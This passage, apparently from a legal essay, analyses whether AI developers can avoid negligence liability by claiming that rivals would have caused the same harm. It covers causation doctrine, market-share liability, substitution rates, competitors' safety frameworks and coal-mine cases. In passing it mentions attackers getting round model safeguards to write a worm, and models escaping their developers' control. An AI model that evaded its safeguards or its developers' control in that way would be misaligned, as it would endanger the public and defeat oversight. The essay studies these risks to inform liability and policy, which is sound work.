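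A victim of Lab A is in a similar position. If Lab B's carelessness would otherwise have injured her, she would have had a claim against Lab B, and Lab A's conduct has deprived her of it. This reasoning is weaker if Lab B is insolvent or beyond the reach of the courts, since that claim would have been worth little. Even then, Lab A would be asking for lower damages because its rival could not be made to pay.

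The draft also contains a comment that courts should not cut off damages for a loss because of hypothetical events that did not occur. Sebok thinks this is hard to reconcile with the rule about later illness, since a court applying that rule has to imagine how long the victim would have kept working. The comment is simpler to apply to Lab A, because a disaster that Lab B might have caused, but never did, is a hypothetical event.

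### The chance that a rival would have caused the same harm

The inevitability claim would often fail even if courts considered such hypothetical disasters. Suppose Lab A's model causes the $200 billion harm, and Lab A points out that Lab B was also running a 1% risk of causing a similar harm that year. If the two risks are independent, there is a 99% chance that no such harm would have happened that year without Lab A.

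If *n* independent rivals each run a 1% risk of causing such a harm, the chance that at least one of them does is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which rises slowly as *n* grows.

| Independent rivals, each with a 1% annual risk | Chance that at least one causes such a harm that year |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 5 | 4.9% |
| 20 | 18.2% |
| 68 | 49.5% |
| 69 | 50.02% |

It therefore takes 69 equally dangerous rivals to make a similar harm more likely than not. With only five rivals, each would have to pose an annual risk of about 13%. If "almost certainly" in Wright's stricter standard means a 95% chance, Lab A would need 299 rivals with a 1% risk each to meet it.

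Lab A might argue instead that the harm would have happened eventually. With five rivals, the chance of that passes 50% after fourteen years. But a plaintiff who loses her health fourteen years later has had fourteen more years of good health, and by then somebody may have found a way to prevent the harm. The later disaster might also have missed this plaintiff, for example if an epidemic had started in another country or a cyberattack had hit another power grid.

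The two labs were equally likely to cause a disaster before either did, which is relevant to how a regulator should divide its attention between them. But their equal risk didn't make a disaster inevitable. Each lab had only a 1% chance of causing one, and Lab B's chance is still only 1% after Lab A's model has caused one.

### An attacker who would have used another model

The calculation assumes that the risks are independent. This is a reasonable first assumption for some accidents, such as a mistake in setting up one company's test environment, although companies that use similar training methods may produce models with similar faults. It is a poor assumption for misuse, because a criminal who is determined to write a computer worm may turn to Lab B's model if Lab A's safeguards block him. If Lab B's model is just as capable and has no safeguards, the chance that he succeeds anyway could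 be 90% rather than 1%.

This is the developer's best case for inevitability. For it to succeed, the evidence would have to support all of the following:

- Lab B's model was available to this attacker at the time.
- It was capable enough to give him the help he needed.
- It would have given him that help, or he could have got round its safeguards.
- He would have switched to it instead of giving up or getting caught.
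- The resulting attack would have hit the same plaintiff at about the same time and done about as much damage.

A chain of steps can be unlikely even when each step is likely. If each of the five steps had an 85% chance of being true, given that the earlier ones were true, the chance that all five were true would be 44%. The steps' chances would need to average about 87% for the total to pass one half.

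Some of this evidence should be available. Experts could test the attacker's requests on the version of Lab B's model that was on sale when he attacked. His messages might show whether he knew about other models, and whether he gave up easily when one refused him. Lab A's argument would fail if he had tried Lab B's model first without success, but would be much stronger if he had already obtained most of the worm from that model.

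The law is less clear about who has to prove what. Section 28 of the Third Restatement ordinarily requires the plaintiff to prove factual causation, so read literally, she must show that the attacker would probably have failed with another model. In *Kingston*, however, the railway had to prove its excuse about the other fire, and Wright would put the burden on any defendant that admits causing the harm but argues that the victim would have suffered it anyway. In practice, a plaintiff who shows that Lab A's model wrote the worm, and that a reasonable safeguard would have made it refuse, has given the jury enough evidence to find causation, so Lab A would be unwise to rely only on the existence of a competitor.

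Even if Lab A proved every step, it would face a further problem, which depends on whether Lab B was careless or reasonable in releasing an unguarded model. If Lab B was careless, Lab A is using another company's wrong as its excuse, and Lab B could make the same argument about Lab A if the attacker had chosen Lab B's model instead. Both would escape liability, the result Owen refused to accept. If Lab B was reasonable, Lab A could probably defend its own release on the same grounds, and the case would end on breach before the jury reached causation.

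The argument is strongest when the two companies' situations differ. Suppose Lab B published its model's weights, the files that anyone can copy and run, before researchers knew the model could write worms. Lab B may have acted reasonably, and nobody can recall the copies. Lab A later left out a safeguard even though it knew about the danger. Lab A was careless if the safeguard was still worth having, but it can argue with some justification that its attacker already had a lawful alternative on his computer. A court might accept that argument on causation. It might also rule that there was no breach because the safeguard would have prevented too little harm to be worth requiring.

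### Whether the breach itself caused the harm

The plaintiff must also connect her injury to the careless part of the defendant's conduct, which scholars call tortious-aspect causation. She cannot do this if Lab A's model would still have injured her with the missing safeguard in place. In a case described by Oxford University Press, an employer failed to supply a workman with a safety harness, and the workman died in an accident. The employer won because the workman regularly refused to wear one. In *The T.J. Hooper*, by contrast, the masters testified that they would have acted on the forecast, which connected the missing radios to the loss.

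According to Ramakrishnan, Gabriel Weil has argued that this requirement will make it difficult to hold AI developers liable. If a developer skips a safety test and its model then gives dangerous advice, the model is too opaque for the plaintiff to trace the advice back to the missing test. Weil concludes that developers should be strictly liable, so that plaintiffs don't have to prove that connection.

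Ramakrishnan replies that courts have dealt with this difficulty before. When a company fails to warn of a danger, the victim can rarely prove that she would have read and obeyed a warning. Many courts therefore apply a heeding presumption, which lets her case reach the jury on fairly weak evidence. In *Haft v. Lone Palm Hotel* (1970), a father and son drowned in a motel pool that had no lifeguard, and nobody saw how it happened. The Supreme Court of California made the motel prove that the lack of a lifeguard had not caused the deaths.

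*Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998) is closer to the AI problem. Government medical staff told Patricia Zuchowicz to take twice the maximum recommended dose of a drug, and she developed a fatal lung disease. Her side had to show that the overdose, and not just the drug, had caused the disease, because prescribing a normal dose would not have been careless. Judge Guido Calabresi held that if an act is negligent because it makes a particular type of accident more likely, and that type of accident happens, a court may find that the negligence caused it. The defendant can then offer evidence to the contrary.

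Ramakrishnan acknowledges that Calabresi's version of the rule may be especially favourable to plaintiffs. But he finds the same tendency throughout negligence law, partly because juries usually decide breach and causation in a single verdict. In *Gardner v. National Bulk Carriers* (1962), a captain did not turn back for a crew member last seen more than five hours before anyone missed him. Nobody could say whether a search would have saved him, but the court of appeals still required the shipowner to pay full damages.

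These cases answer Weil well when the missing precaution targeted the danger that materialised. If a developer never tested long conversations and its model encouraged a user's suicide during one, a jury could infer the causal connection much as Calabresi did. The answer is weaker when the complaint is that a company hurried or employed too few safety researchers, because it is hard to say what another month of work would have found. The developer can also reply, like the employer in the harness case, that testing would have made no difference, but it then has to tell the jury that it would have ignored its own test results.

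Statistics may sometimes supply the missing evidence. Lab A's model carries a 1% risk without the safeguard and a 0.4% risk with it. If the safeguard works by preventing some of the harms that would otherwise occur, it would prevent six out of ten, so there is a 60% chance that leaving it out caused any given harm. Similarly, according to the American Law Institute, courts have generally let a jury decide what caused a plaintiff's disease when exposure to a toxic substance more than doubles the rate of the disease. Leaving out the safeguard multiplies the risk by 2.5. If the safeguard cut the risk only to 0.6%, it would prevent four harms in ten, and the plaintiff would need more specific evidence.

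This calculation also makes the inevitability claim slightly stronger against the plaintiff than it was when Lab A's conduct accounted for the whole risk. Nineteen independent rivals, rather than 69, would now bring the chance that the safeguard would have avoided such a harm that year below one half. But even if a court counted the hypothetical disasters of five such rivals, that chance would fall only from 60% to 57%. A frontier developer has only a handful of rivals, so the uncertainty about whether the safeguard would have worked is still a much larger problem for the plaintiff. For catastrophes, both risk figures would also have to come from estimates rather than experience, and the developer would probably have made most of those estimates.

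### Racing as a reason for liability

The developer has so far cited its rivals as an excuse, but in *Bierczynski v. Rogers* (1968), the Supreme Court of Delaware held one competitor in a race liable for the other's crash. Two teenagers were speeding along a public road when one lost control and hit an oncoming car. The other, Ronald Bierczynski, stopped in his own lane without hitting anyone. The court upheld a verdict against both. Delaware had no statute against racing, but the court held that racing on a public road was negligent in itself and that all participants were liable for the resulting injuries, whichever car caused them.

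If the same rule applied to frontier AI, Lab A could be liable for harm that Lab B's model caused. The situations are somewhat similar, since each company's speed puts pressure on the others. Van der Merwe and colleagues warned of this effect. A developer that makes the competitive-cost claim in its defence admits that this pressure affected it, which would help a plaintiff show that haste at one company leads to haste at another.

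But the two teenagers had chosen to race each other, even if neither said so, and the race consisted of driving dangerously fast. AI companies can compete without any understanding between them, and much of their competition is over price and usefulness, which the law encourages. A plaintiff would need to show that the companies had at least tacitly agreed to do something careless, such as dropping a safeguard or keeping quiet about a danger, and matching a rival's launch date isn't enough to show that.

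The Supreme Court of California took this view in *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980). The case concerned DES, a drug that pregnant women took to prevent miscarriage and that caused cancer in some of their daughters. Judith Sindell alleged that the manufacturers had acted together because they relied on one another's tests and copied one another's marketing. The court rejected this argument because companies in an industry commonly borrow from each other's experience, and if that were enough, almost any manufacturer could be liable for every defective product its industry made. The same reasoning would defeat most claims that AI companies are acting in concert merely because they follow each other.

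An earlier federal trial court decision, *Hall v. E. I. du Pont de Nemours* (1972), may be more useful to plaintiffs. Blasting caps had injured children who could not identify the manufacturer. The judge allowed claims to proceed against six companies, nearly the whole American industry, and their trade association, on the theory that they had jointly controlled the risk by following common safety practices. The court in *Sindell* refused to extend this theory to some two hundred DES manufacturers. Frontier AI has few leading companies, so the number of defendants would be less of an obstacle. The plaintiff would still have to prove that the companies had set their safety practices together, and their safety frameworks differ too much to be sufficient proof.

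### Sharing liability when nobody can identify the model

*Sindell* is famous for dividing liability by market share. Sindell could not find out which company had made the pills her mother took decades earlier, and the manufacturers had all used the same formula. The court allowed her to sue companies that together had sold a substantial share of the DES her mother might have taken. Each would pay a part of her damages equal to its share of the market, unless it proved that it could not have made the pills her mother took. The companies had to share the damages even though, if any one of them had stayed out of the market, a pharmacist could have supplied another company's identical pills.

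AI attacks can raise the same identification problem. Ramakrishnan points out that a company that runs its model on its own computers can keep records of how people use it, while a victim may be unable to show that an attacker used a particular open model. Requiring victims to prove causation can therefore encourage developers to release models openly, even though that is riskier. Market-share liability would weaken that incentive, because a company could no longer escape liability by making its model hard to trace.

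But market share works as a measure of responsibility only if the products are about equally dangerous. DES pills were, because they were made to one formula, but AI models differ in what they can do and in how well their developers guard them. Suppose that Lab A has added its safeguard and has 60% of the market, while Lab B has left its safeguard out and has 40%. Their risks are 0.4% and 1%, so Lab A accounts for about 29% of the combined danger but would pay 60% of the damages, which penalises the more careful company for its success. New York's highest court refused to apply market-share liability to handguns in *Hamilton v. Beretta* (2001), partly because guns are not identical products, and AI developers could make the same objection.

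The plaintiff has another option if only a few models could have caused the harm. Under section 28 of the Third Restatement, each defendant must prove that it did not cause the injury if she sues all those whose wrongful conduct exposed her to the risk and proves that at least one of them caused it, but cannot reasonably prove which. This fits a small industry better than market-share liability does. The rule would not apply if one of the possible models came from a foreign company she could not sue, or from a developer that had taken reasonable care. A court that wanted to divide the damages in such a case would need evidence of how much danger each model had created, which sales figures do not measure.

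## Whether a worse builder would take the developer's place

A developer that cannot show that its victim would have suffered the same injury anyway may still argue that its presence in the market lowers the total risk to the public from all companies' models. Anthropic gave a version of this argument as a main reason for rewriting its safety policy in February 2026.

### The premises of the claim

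The claim works only if all of these are true:

- Rivals will go ahead with dangerous systems whatever the developer does.
- Those rivals are less careful than the developer.
- If the developer held back, some of its users, staff and investment would move to them.
- The developer's presence lowers total risk, after counting the risk from its own models and any help it gives its rivals.
- No other course open to the developer would do more for safety.

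The first two premises give Lab A little excuse without the third, that a reckless rival would gain from Lab A's restraint. If the rival gains nothing, it is equally dangerous whether or not Lab A adds a safeguard, so the rival's recklessness is no reason to leave the safeguard out.

The fourth premise needs scrutiny, because a company can be more careful than all its rivals and still add to the total risk. With its safeguard, Lab A runs a 0.4% risk of causing the $200 billion harm, compared with Lab B's 1%. But Lab A's presence lowers the total risk only if it cuts Lab B's risk by more than about 0.4 percentage points, either by taking some of Lab B's business or by getting Lab B to be more careful.

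The fifth premise matters because a developer has options besides carrying on as before or leaving the industry. It can release a model later with better safeguards, sell it only to selected customers, or campaign for rules that bind everyone. Lab A is being asked only to add its safeguard before it releases the model, not to close down. If it justifies staying in the industry by saying that it takes more care than others, it cannot easily use that justification to excuse taking less care.

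### Safety frameworks that depend on rivals

In *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI in London, Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) reviewed the safety frameworks of thirteen organisations. They found that at least six (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon) referred openly or by implication to a model's risk relative to competitors' models. xAI had also published a framework, but they did not count it among the six.

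OpenAI's clause is in section 4.3 of its Preparedness Framework of April 2025. It applies when another developer releases a system with a highly dangerous capability and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first "rigorously confirm" that this has happened. It may then adjust its own safeguards for that capability on three conditions:

- It judges that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
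- It publicly acknowledges the change.
- It keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's and shares information to support this.

OpenAI's reasoning is closer to the inevitability claim than to the safer-builder claim. OpenAI argues that its safeguards prevent less harm once somebody else has made the same capability available, and this would be true even if nobody could take OpenAI's place. The last condition is meant to stop a race to the bottom, but a company can easily be more protective than a rival that has hardly any safeguards.

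In February 2025 Google DeepMind wrote that its adoption of certain protocols might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. It removed that line in September 2025 but kept a statement that some safeguards have much less social value unless the whole industry uses them. It may also lower its security for a model that is no more capable than publicly available models with weaker security. Microsoft and Amazon compare their models with tools that are already available, which may include rivals' models.

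Meta's framework of February 2025 went furthest, in effect using the but-for test as a safety threshold. A model was "critical" only if a catastrophic scenario would not occur without that particular model. Read literally, this threshold fails as the but-for test does when there are two sufficient causes. If two companies release equally dangerous models, neither model is critical, because an attacker could use the other. Williams and colleagues found it unclear how Meta applied the threshold in practice.

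Safety regulators in other industries rarely accept such reasoning. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine a regulator letting an airline lower its standards because a competitor has killed more passengers. European transport rules compare a new system with the state of the art and require it to be at least as safe, whereas the AI clauses compare a developer with the least careful company that has a similar model. The European Union's code of practice seems to let a company compare its model with open models when deciding how to protect it from theft, but it is less clear whether the company may use such comparisons to decide its other safeguards.

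The clauses could also hurt a developer in court. A company that adopts a safeguard and later weakens it because of a rival has shown that it knew about the danger, so it could hardly argue that the harm was unforeseeable.

### Anthropic's change of policy

Anthropic published the first framework of this kind, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. It promised to pause developing and releasing models if it could not put the required safeguards in place in time, except in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe. In October 2024 Anthropic widened the exception into a clause much like the one OpenAI adopted the following year. According to Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, this change meant that all of Anthropic's commitments were already conditional in principle, although many people had understood the promise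 to pause as binding.

Version 3.0, published on February 24, 2026, dropped that promise. Anthropic explains why in the introduction to its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). Its earlier policy aimed to keep the risk from its own models acceptable whatever others did. It now thinks society should care about the combined risk from all developers. It argues that if one company paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, the least careful would set the pace, and responsible companies would lose their ability to do safety research. It therefore separates what it will do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. The policy reached version 3.4 in July, and a page updated on December 2 still listed that version as current (Anthropic, 2026).

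Anthropic added in both February and July that this situation "has not yet arisen", though it considered it likely enough to prepare for. So the company has not asserted that its rivals are moving ahead without strong safeguards. To use this excuse, a developer sued over a model from this period would have to prove that rivals were doing so, which Anthropic did not claim in its own policy.

Anthropic (2026) also gave other reasons for the change. It said that its tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. For example, its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those results did not show that the risk was high. It also said that politicians had become more interested in competitiveness than in safety, and that a single company might be unable to meet the strictest requirements.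 The research organisation RAND had said that security strong enough to stop the most capable states from stealing a model was "currently not possible". This last reason concerns feasibility, so it would apply even if every rival were careful.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, had helped invent such policies in 2023. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), he recalls that one goal was to make companies work urgently on safeguards. He thought companies would do so if missing a public standard was embarrassing, even if the commitment was not ironclad.

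The new policy lets Anthropic make a version of the safer-builder claim, subject to certain procedures. Anthropic uses "marginal risk analysis" to mean arguing that the risks from its own systems are relatively lower in light of "the risks unavoidably posed by other AI systems". In writing "unavoidably", Anthropic assumes the first premise, since it would have to show that rivals' risks can't be avoided.

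Anthropic promises to say when it thinks a model poses significant risk in absolute terms, even if the model adds little to the risk from other developers. It publishes a risk report every three to six months, covering the risk that remains from each kind of threat after its safeguards. If it finds that the risk from the whole industry is high, and it justifies going ahead partly by marginal risk, it must also explain:

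- how its models and safeguards compare with those of relevant competitors
- how that comparison affected its assessment
- what benefits it sees in keeping its models available or advancing them further
- what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation

The chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy normally approve a risk report. If marginal risk plays a major role in the decision, the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve the report. Anthropic set up the trust to help keep the company to its public mission.

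These procedures could help both sides in a lawsuit. A developer that wrote a detailed analysis before the release is more believable than one that first argues after an accident that a worse builder would have taken its place. But a plaintiff could use the developer's admission that the absolute risk was significant to prove that the harm was foreseeable, and the developer would then depend heavily on its justification for taking that risk.

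### Anthropic's commitments about competitors

Appendix A of the policy covers three situations, the first two of which concern "highly capable" models. Anthropic defines these as models that can replace all of its researchers and research engineers at a competitive cost, or that are part of a dramatic acceleration in AI progress caused by automated research.

| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
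|---|---|
| It has built or will imminently build a highly capable model, and clear evidence shows that no competitor will do so soon | Require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and delay development and release as needed until it has one or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Match or exceed those competitors' overall reduction of risk, as far as it can tell, and delay as needed until it does |
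| Strong evidence shows that a competitor has a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

Anthropic calls these commitments high-level and limited, and warns that it will often lack the information to know whether they apply. It can still pause in other circumstances, and says it would "strongly consider" doing so to make its models safer.

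The table has no row for a close race in which at least one competitor is careless, which is the situation the safer-builder claim describes. Anthropic does not promise to delay in that situation. The first commitment also expires when a competitor catches up, so a careful leader would use up its lead on safety and then be free to proceed.

Uncertainty also has opposite effects under the two companies' policies. OpenAI must confirm that a rival is careless before it may lower its safeguards, so they stay in place while it is unsure. Anthropic has no duty to delay unless it has clear evidence that it is well ahead or strong evidence that its competitors are careful. Williams and Freund describe a related change in Anthropic's starting point. The company used to begin with strict safeguards and could lower them if rivals did less, but now it begins with more modest ones and adopts the stricter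 ones if rivals do so or it has a clear lead.

The third row is the most useful to a plaintiff, because it amounts to a promise to copy better practice when copying is affordable.

### Absolute and marginal risk

Absolute risk is the risk that a developer's own system poses, without subtracting the risk that others would pose. Marginal risk is what the system adds to the risk that others already pose. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) uses "absolute" slightly differently, for the risk there would be if every developer had models and practices like Anthropic's. This is a useful test because a company cannot pass it by pointing to a worse developer. The table applies these measures to the two labs, assuming that their risks are independent and that Lab B poses a 1% risk whatever Lab A does.

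| Chance of a $200 billion harm this year | Lab A releases now | Lab A adds the safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| From Lab A alone (absolute risk) | 1% | 0.4% |
| If both labs behaved like Lab A | 1.99% | 0.80% |
| From Lab A and Lab B as they are | 1.99% | 1.40% |
| Added by Lab A (marginal risk) | 0.99% | 0.40% |

When Lab A's danger adds to Lab B's, Lab A's marginal risk is almost the same as its absolute risk, so comparing itself with Lab B gives it almost no excuse. The two figures differ greatly only when one lab's danger replaces the other's. For example, if nine out of ten attackers who succeed with Lab A's model would have succeeded with Lab B's, Lab A's marginal risk from misuse is only a tenth of its absolute risk. A developer should therefore specify which harm it means. A low marginal risk of helping someone build a weapon is no evidence that a model is unlikely to escape its developer's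 control. Williams and colleagues point out that two models that each carry a 1% chance of escape could together double the probability of one, and that escaped models might make each other more dangerous.

In the February report, Anthropic rated the risk from three of its four priority threats as very low and the fourth as low with substantial uncertainty. It concluded that its work passed a cost-benefit test for society, so it did not need to rely on marginal risk. It added that if the risks rise, it may have to rely more on its arguments about the benefits of staying at the frontier. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, noted that the August report again discussed both overall and marginal risk. He wrote in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the Long-Term Benefit Trust had the power to request an outside review of the August report but had not done so.

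### How much of the avoided risk comes back

The figures for Lab A have so far assumed that Lab B's risk stays the same. If the safer-builder claim is right, Lab B's risk rises because some users and attackers move there. The substitution rate, *s*, is the share of the risk avoided at Lab A that reappears at Lab B. Lab A's safeguard avoids $1.2 billion of expected harm at Lab A, so it avoids (1 − *s*) × $1.2 billion overall. The safeguard costs society $400 million, excluding profit that merely moves from one lab to the other.

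| Substitution rate | Expected harm avoided overall | Net benefit of the safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1.2 billion | $800 million |
| 25% | $900 million | $500 million |
| 50% | $600 million | $200 million |
| Two thirds | $400 million | None |
| 80% | $240 million | −$160 million |
| 100% | None | −$400 million |
| 120% | −$240 million | −$640 million |

The safeguard is worth its cost until *s* reaches two thirds. Between two thirds and one, it still reduces total risk, but not by enough to justify its cost. Lab A's restraint raises total risk, as the full safer-builder claim requires, only when *s* is above one. Lab A could therefore win the argument about breach by proving less than it usually asserts. It would still have to prove that most of the risk comes back, and showing that a rival would pick up a few customers is not enough.

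The substitution rate *s* that would excuse leaving out a safeguard depends on the safeguard's cost. If *C* is its cost to society and *R* is the expected harm avoided at Lab A, the safeguard is worthwhile as long as *s* is below 1 − *C*/*R*. The rate would have to reach 95% to excuse leaving out a $60 million safeguard, but 10% would be enough for one that cost $1.08 billion. The safer-builder claim is therefore a weak excuse for skipping cheap precautions, such as checking that a test is cut off from the internet, and a stronger one for forgoing a long pause.

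A rough calculation shows what a substitution rate of two thirds would require. Suppose both labs have equally heavy use and risk grows in proportion to use. If all of Lab A's users moved to Lab B for the three months of delay, Lab B would have 25% more use over the year, and its risk would rise from 1% to 1.25%. This increase is 42% of the 0.6 percentage points of risk that Lab A avoids. If a fifth of these users then stayed with Lab B for the other nine months, its risk would rise to 1.4% and the substitution rate would reach two thirds. This ignores the small fall in Lab A's own risk as it loses users. Lab A would probably keep some users, since it would still be selling its previous model, but the result shows why a developer worries more about losing customers for good than about losing them for a few months.

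The rate can also be negative. If Lab A's example led Lab B to add a weaker safeguard that cut its risk from 1% to 0.7%, *s* would be −50% and the expected harm avoided would rise to $1.8 billion.

### Evidence about the substitution rate

Some of the evidence would be ordinary business records. Economists who study mergers estimate what share of customers leaving one company would go to a particular competitor, and they could do the same for AI companies by studying earlier delays and withdrawals. They would also need to know whether Lab B had enough computing power to serve the new users. But the number of customers who switch does not measure the added risk, because one competent terrorist using Lab B's model may add far more danger of an epidemic than a thousand accountants.

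Williams and colleagues argue that when a company lowers its safeguards to a rival's level, the total risk of deliberate misuse stays the same only if three conditions hold. Attackers must know about the rival's dangerous model, be able to switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using both models together. Williams and colleagues found the first two questionable, and the third unlikely because models have different strengths. For accidents, such as bad medical advice, total risk stays the same only if the number of people exposed does not rise.

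A developer that says its rivals would never hold back also has to explain why the two leading ones did in 2026. In August, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), Anthropic had no plans to release a model stronger than those on sale, and OpenAI was slowing the release of its Astra model because it could not rule out that the model had critical hacking abilities. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September. On November 30, CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) reported that Anthropic was holding back its newest model for six weeks to improve its safeguards. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said the delay could last longer if he was not satisfied with progress by January.

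These decisions are weaker evidence about the race to build more powerful systems. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) described a pause in general release, but a company can withhold a model from customers and still use it to develop the next one. An analyst told Axios in August that if everyone else slowed down and Anthropic did not pause internally, Anthropic would probably be the first to build AI as capable as people. Anthropic would then be setting the pace, even though it writes more than any other company about the danger of careless rivals.

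A developer is poorly placed to judge how likely a worse builder is to take its place. It has to decide whether a rival's model has reached a dangerous level, whether the rival's safeguards are weaker, and whether lowering its own would increase total risk. Companies keep some safeguards secret, and outsiders cannot see everything they do before release. Mistakes on the first two questions would usually favour the developer, which may overestimate what the rival's model can do or miss safeguards it cannot see.

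Developers struggle to assess even their own models, so they will have more trouble proving how dangerous another developer's model is. METR (2026) reviewed the automated research section of Anthropic's February report, where the company had concluded that the risk of catastrophe was very low. METR found that the report did not adequately support that conclusion and had significant problems of analytical rigour. Anthropic deserves some credit, because it gave METR unpublished material and METR published an unfavourable verdict.

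The developer also gains from a high estimate. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #86* that Anthropic raised more than $81 billion in its November public offering, at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. A company worth that much has a very large financial interest in concluding that the world is safer if it carries on, even if its leaders sincerely believe this, so a jury would have good reason to want evidence from somebody else.

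### The same argument about coal and oil

Fossil fuel producers have used similar reasoning for years. They argue that if they do not dig up their coal, another mine will supply coal in its place, and the climate will be no better off. Economists call this perfect substitution, meaning a substitution rate of 100%.

In *WildEarth Guardians v. Bureau of Land Management* (2017), the Bureau had approved leases for about two billion tons of coal to extend two Wyoming mines that together produced nearly a fifth of America's coal. It assumed that refusing the leases would not change national emissions. The Court of Appeals for the Tenth Circuit held that this assumption was irrational and had no evidence to support it. The court reasoned that taking so much cheap coal off the market would raise the price of coal, and power companies would then burn less of it. The court ordered a new analysis but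 did not cancel the leases.

This was an administrative law case. The statute required the agency to study the environmental effects of its decision, but the agency could still approve the mine after studying them properly. The Supreme Court told judges to defer more to agencies on such studies in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025), so a similar challenge might now fail. The economic reasoning still applies to AI to the extent that supply is limited. If Lab A's users moved to Lab B and Lab B were short of computer chips, it would have to raise prices or turn some users away. The reasoning is less relevant to a model that anybody can copy at almost no cost.

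*Gloucester Resources v. Minister for Planning* (2019) concerned a proposed coal mine near a country town in New South Wales. The company argued that if the court refused the mine, steelmakers would get their coal from other new mines. Chief Judge Brian Preston found that this was not certain, and added that an unacceptable environmental impact does not become acceptable because a hypothetical and uncertain development might cause the same one. His answer is broader than the American one because it does not depend on estimating the price of coal. But he was applying planning law, under which the court decides afresh whether a project should go ahead, and he would have refused this mine anyway because of its effects on the landscape and the community. He also did not have to decide what would follow if a company proved that another mine would certainly replace its own.

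*Milieudefensie v. Shell* comes closest to negligence, because Milieudefensie, a Dutch environmental group, relied on the unwritten standard of care in general Dutch tort law. In 2021 the district court in The Hague ordered Shell to cut its net emissions, including those from customers who burn its products, to 45% below 2019 levels by 2030. The court rejected Shell's argument that other companies would take over its sales.

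The Hague Court of Appeal reversed the order in November 2024. It agreed that Shell has a duty to limit its emissions, but found no scientific consensus on the percentage by which one company should cut them. It also accepted part of the substitution argument. Shell resells a lot of fuel from other producers, and it could obey the order by reselling less. Another company would then sell the same fuel, and emissions would not fall. But the court said that Shell's planned investment in new oil and gas fields might conflict with its duty. Milieudefensie took the case to the Dutch Supreme Court in February 2025.

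For AI, the most helpful part of these rulings is the distinction between trading and producing. A company that rents out access to another developer's freely downloadable model is much like Shell reselling fuel, because its withdrawal would change little. A company that trains a new and more capable model is more like one that opens a new oil field, because it adds to what is available and cannot point to an existing supply that would replace it.

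None of these cases is a negligence claim for damages. Even the Shell case concerned an order governing future conduct. The cases also involve a harm that depends almost entirely on the total amount of carbon, whoever emits it, which is the best setting for an argument about substitution. The courts still refused to assume perfect substitution when a producer wanted to add to the supply.

### Objections and the developers' answers

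One objection is that one company's use of its clause can justify another's. If the least careful developer drops a safeguard, a second may lower its own in response, and a third may cite them both. Williams and colleagues call this a race to the bottom and also describe a slower version. If five companies each decide that an extra risk of 0.2 percentage points is too small to matter, together they add about one percentage point, as much as Lab A's risk without its safeguard. No single decision looks unreasonable, and nobody is responsible for tracking the total.

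Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, fears that the existence of a worse rival will become "a basically universal excuse" to go ahead whenever stopping would require sacrifice. He also thinks that Anthropic broke promises that people had relied on, and that endorsing the logic of the race makes other companies less willing to make sacrifices for safety. He still credits Anthropic with announcing the policy change before it needed to use it. He quotes Sam Bowman, an Anthropic researcher, who answered that the company had misjudged how the political climate would develop, but that the new commitments still had some weight because they include much more transparency that outsiders can verify.

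Williams and Freund were critical of the change at first but came to view it more favourably. They thought that Anthropic was unlikely ever to have paused under the old policy and could instead have invoked its exception. That would have given it a reason to claim that its marginal risk was small even when it was not. They preferred an honest statement to a promise that the company would not keep, but worried that other companies would copy the weaker commitments without the new reports. Their preference for honesty seems right, since candour makes it easier for others to judge a company. But a developer that openly announces it will take a risk still owes the same care to the people it endangers.

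Mowshowitz promised to admit he was wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at a significant loss to itself. The November 2026 delay is some evidence against his prediction, though six weeks is short and the company may not lose much.

A second objection is that a careful company speeds up the race by joining it. Anthropic concedes much of this in its February report. Competitors may copy its models' abilities by training on their answers, or learn from its ideas, and its commercial success attracts investment to the whole field. Even if its own models are safe, it may be helping others build similar systems without similar safeguards. Anthropic considers the overall effect unclear, since faster progress might also preserve democracies' lead over authoritarian states. The racing model by Armstrong and colleagues gives the objection some support, because teams in it take more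 risk when five compete than when two do.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) accepts that a company at the front accelerates the field, but argues that it also leads other companies to improve their practices, which he calls a "Race to the Top". When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks the recruit to tell the companies that lost out, and he says they almost always become more interested in the practice. Anthropic's announcement gives an example that is easier to check, which is that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of Anthropic's, and lawmakers later required companies to publish them.

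The argument that a careful company sets an example for its rivals is a good reason for it to stay in the industry, but a poor excuse for leaving out a safeguard. If rivals copy good practice, Lab A's restraint spreads to Lab B and the substitution rate falls, perhaps below zero. If they do not, Lab A's example has no benefit. A developer could plausibly reply that rivals copy cheap practices and take advantage of companies that adopt expensive ones, but it would then need evidence about the particular safeguard it left out.

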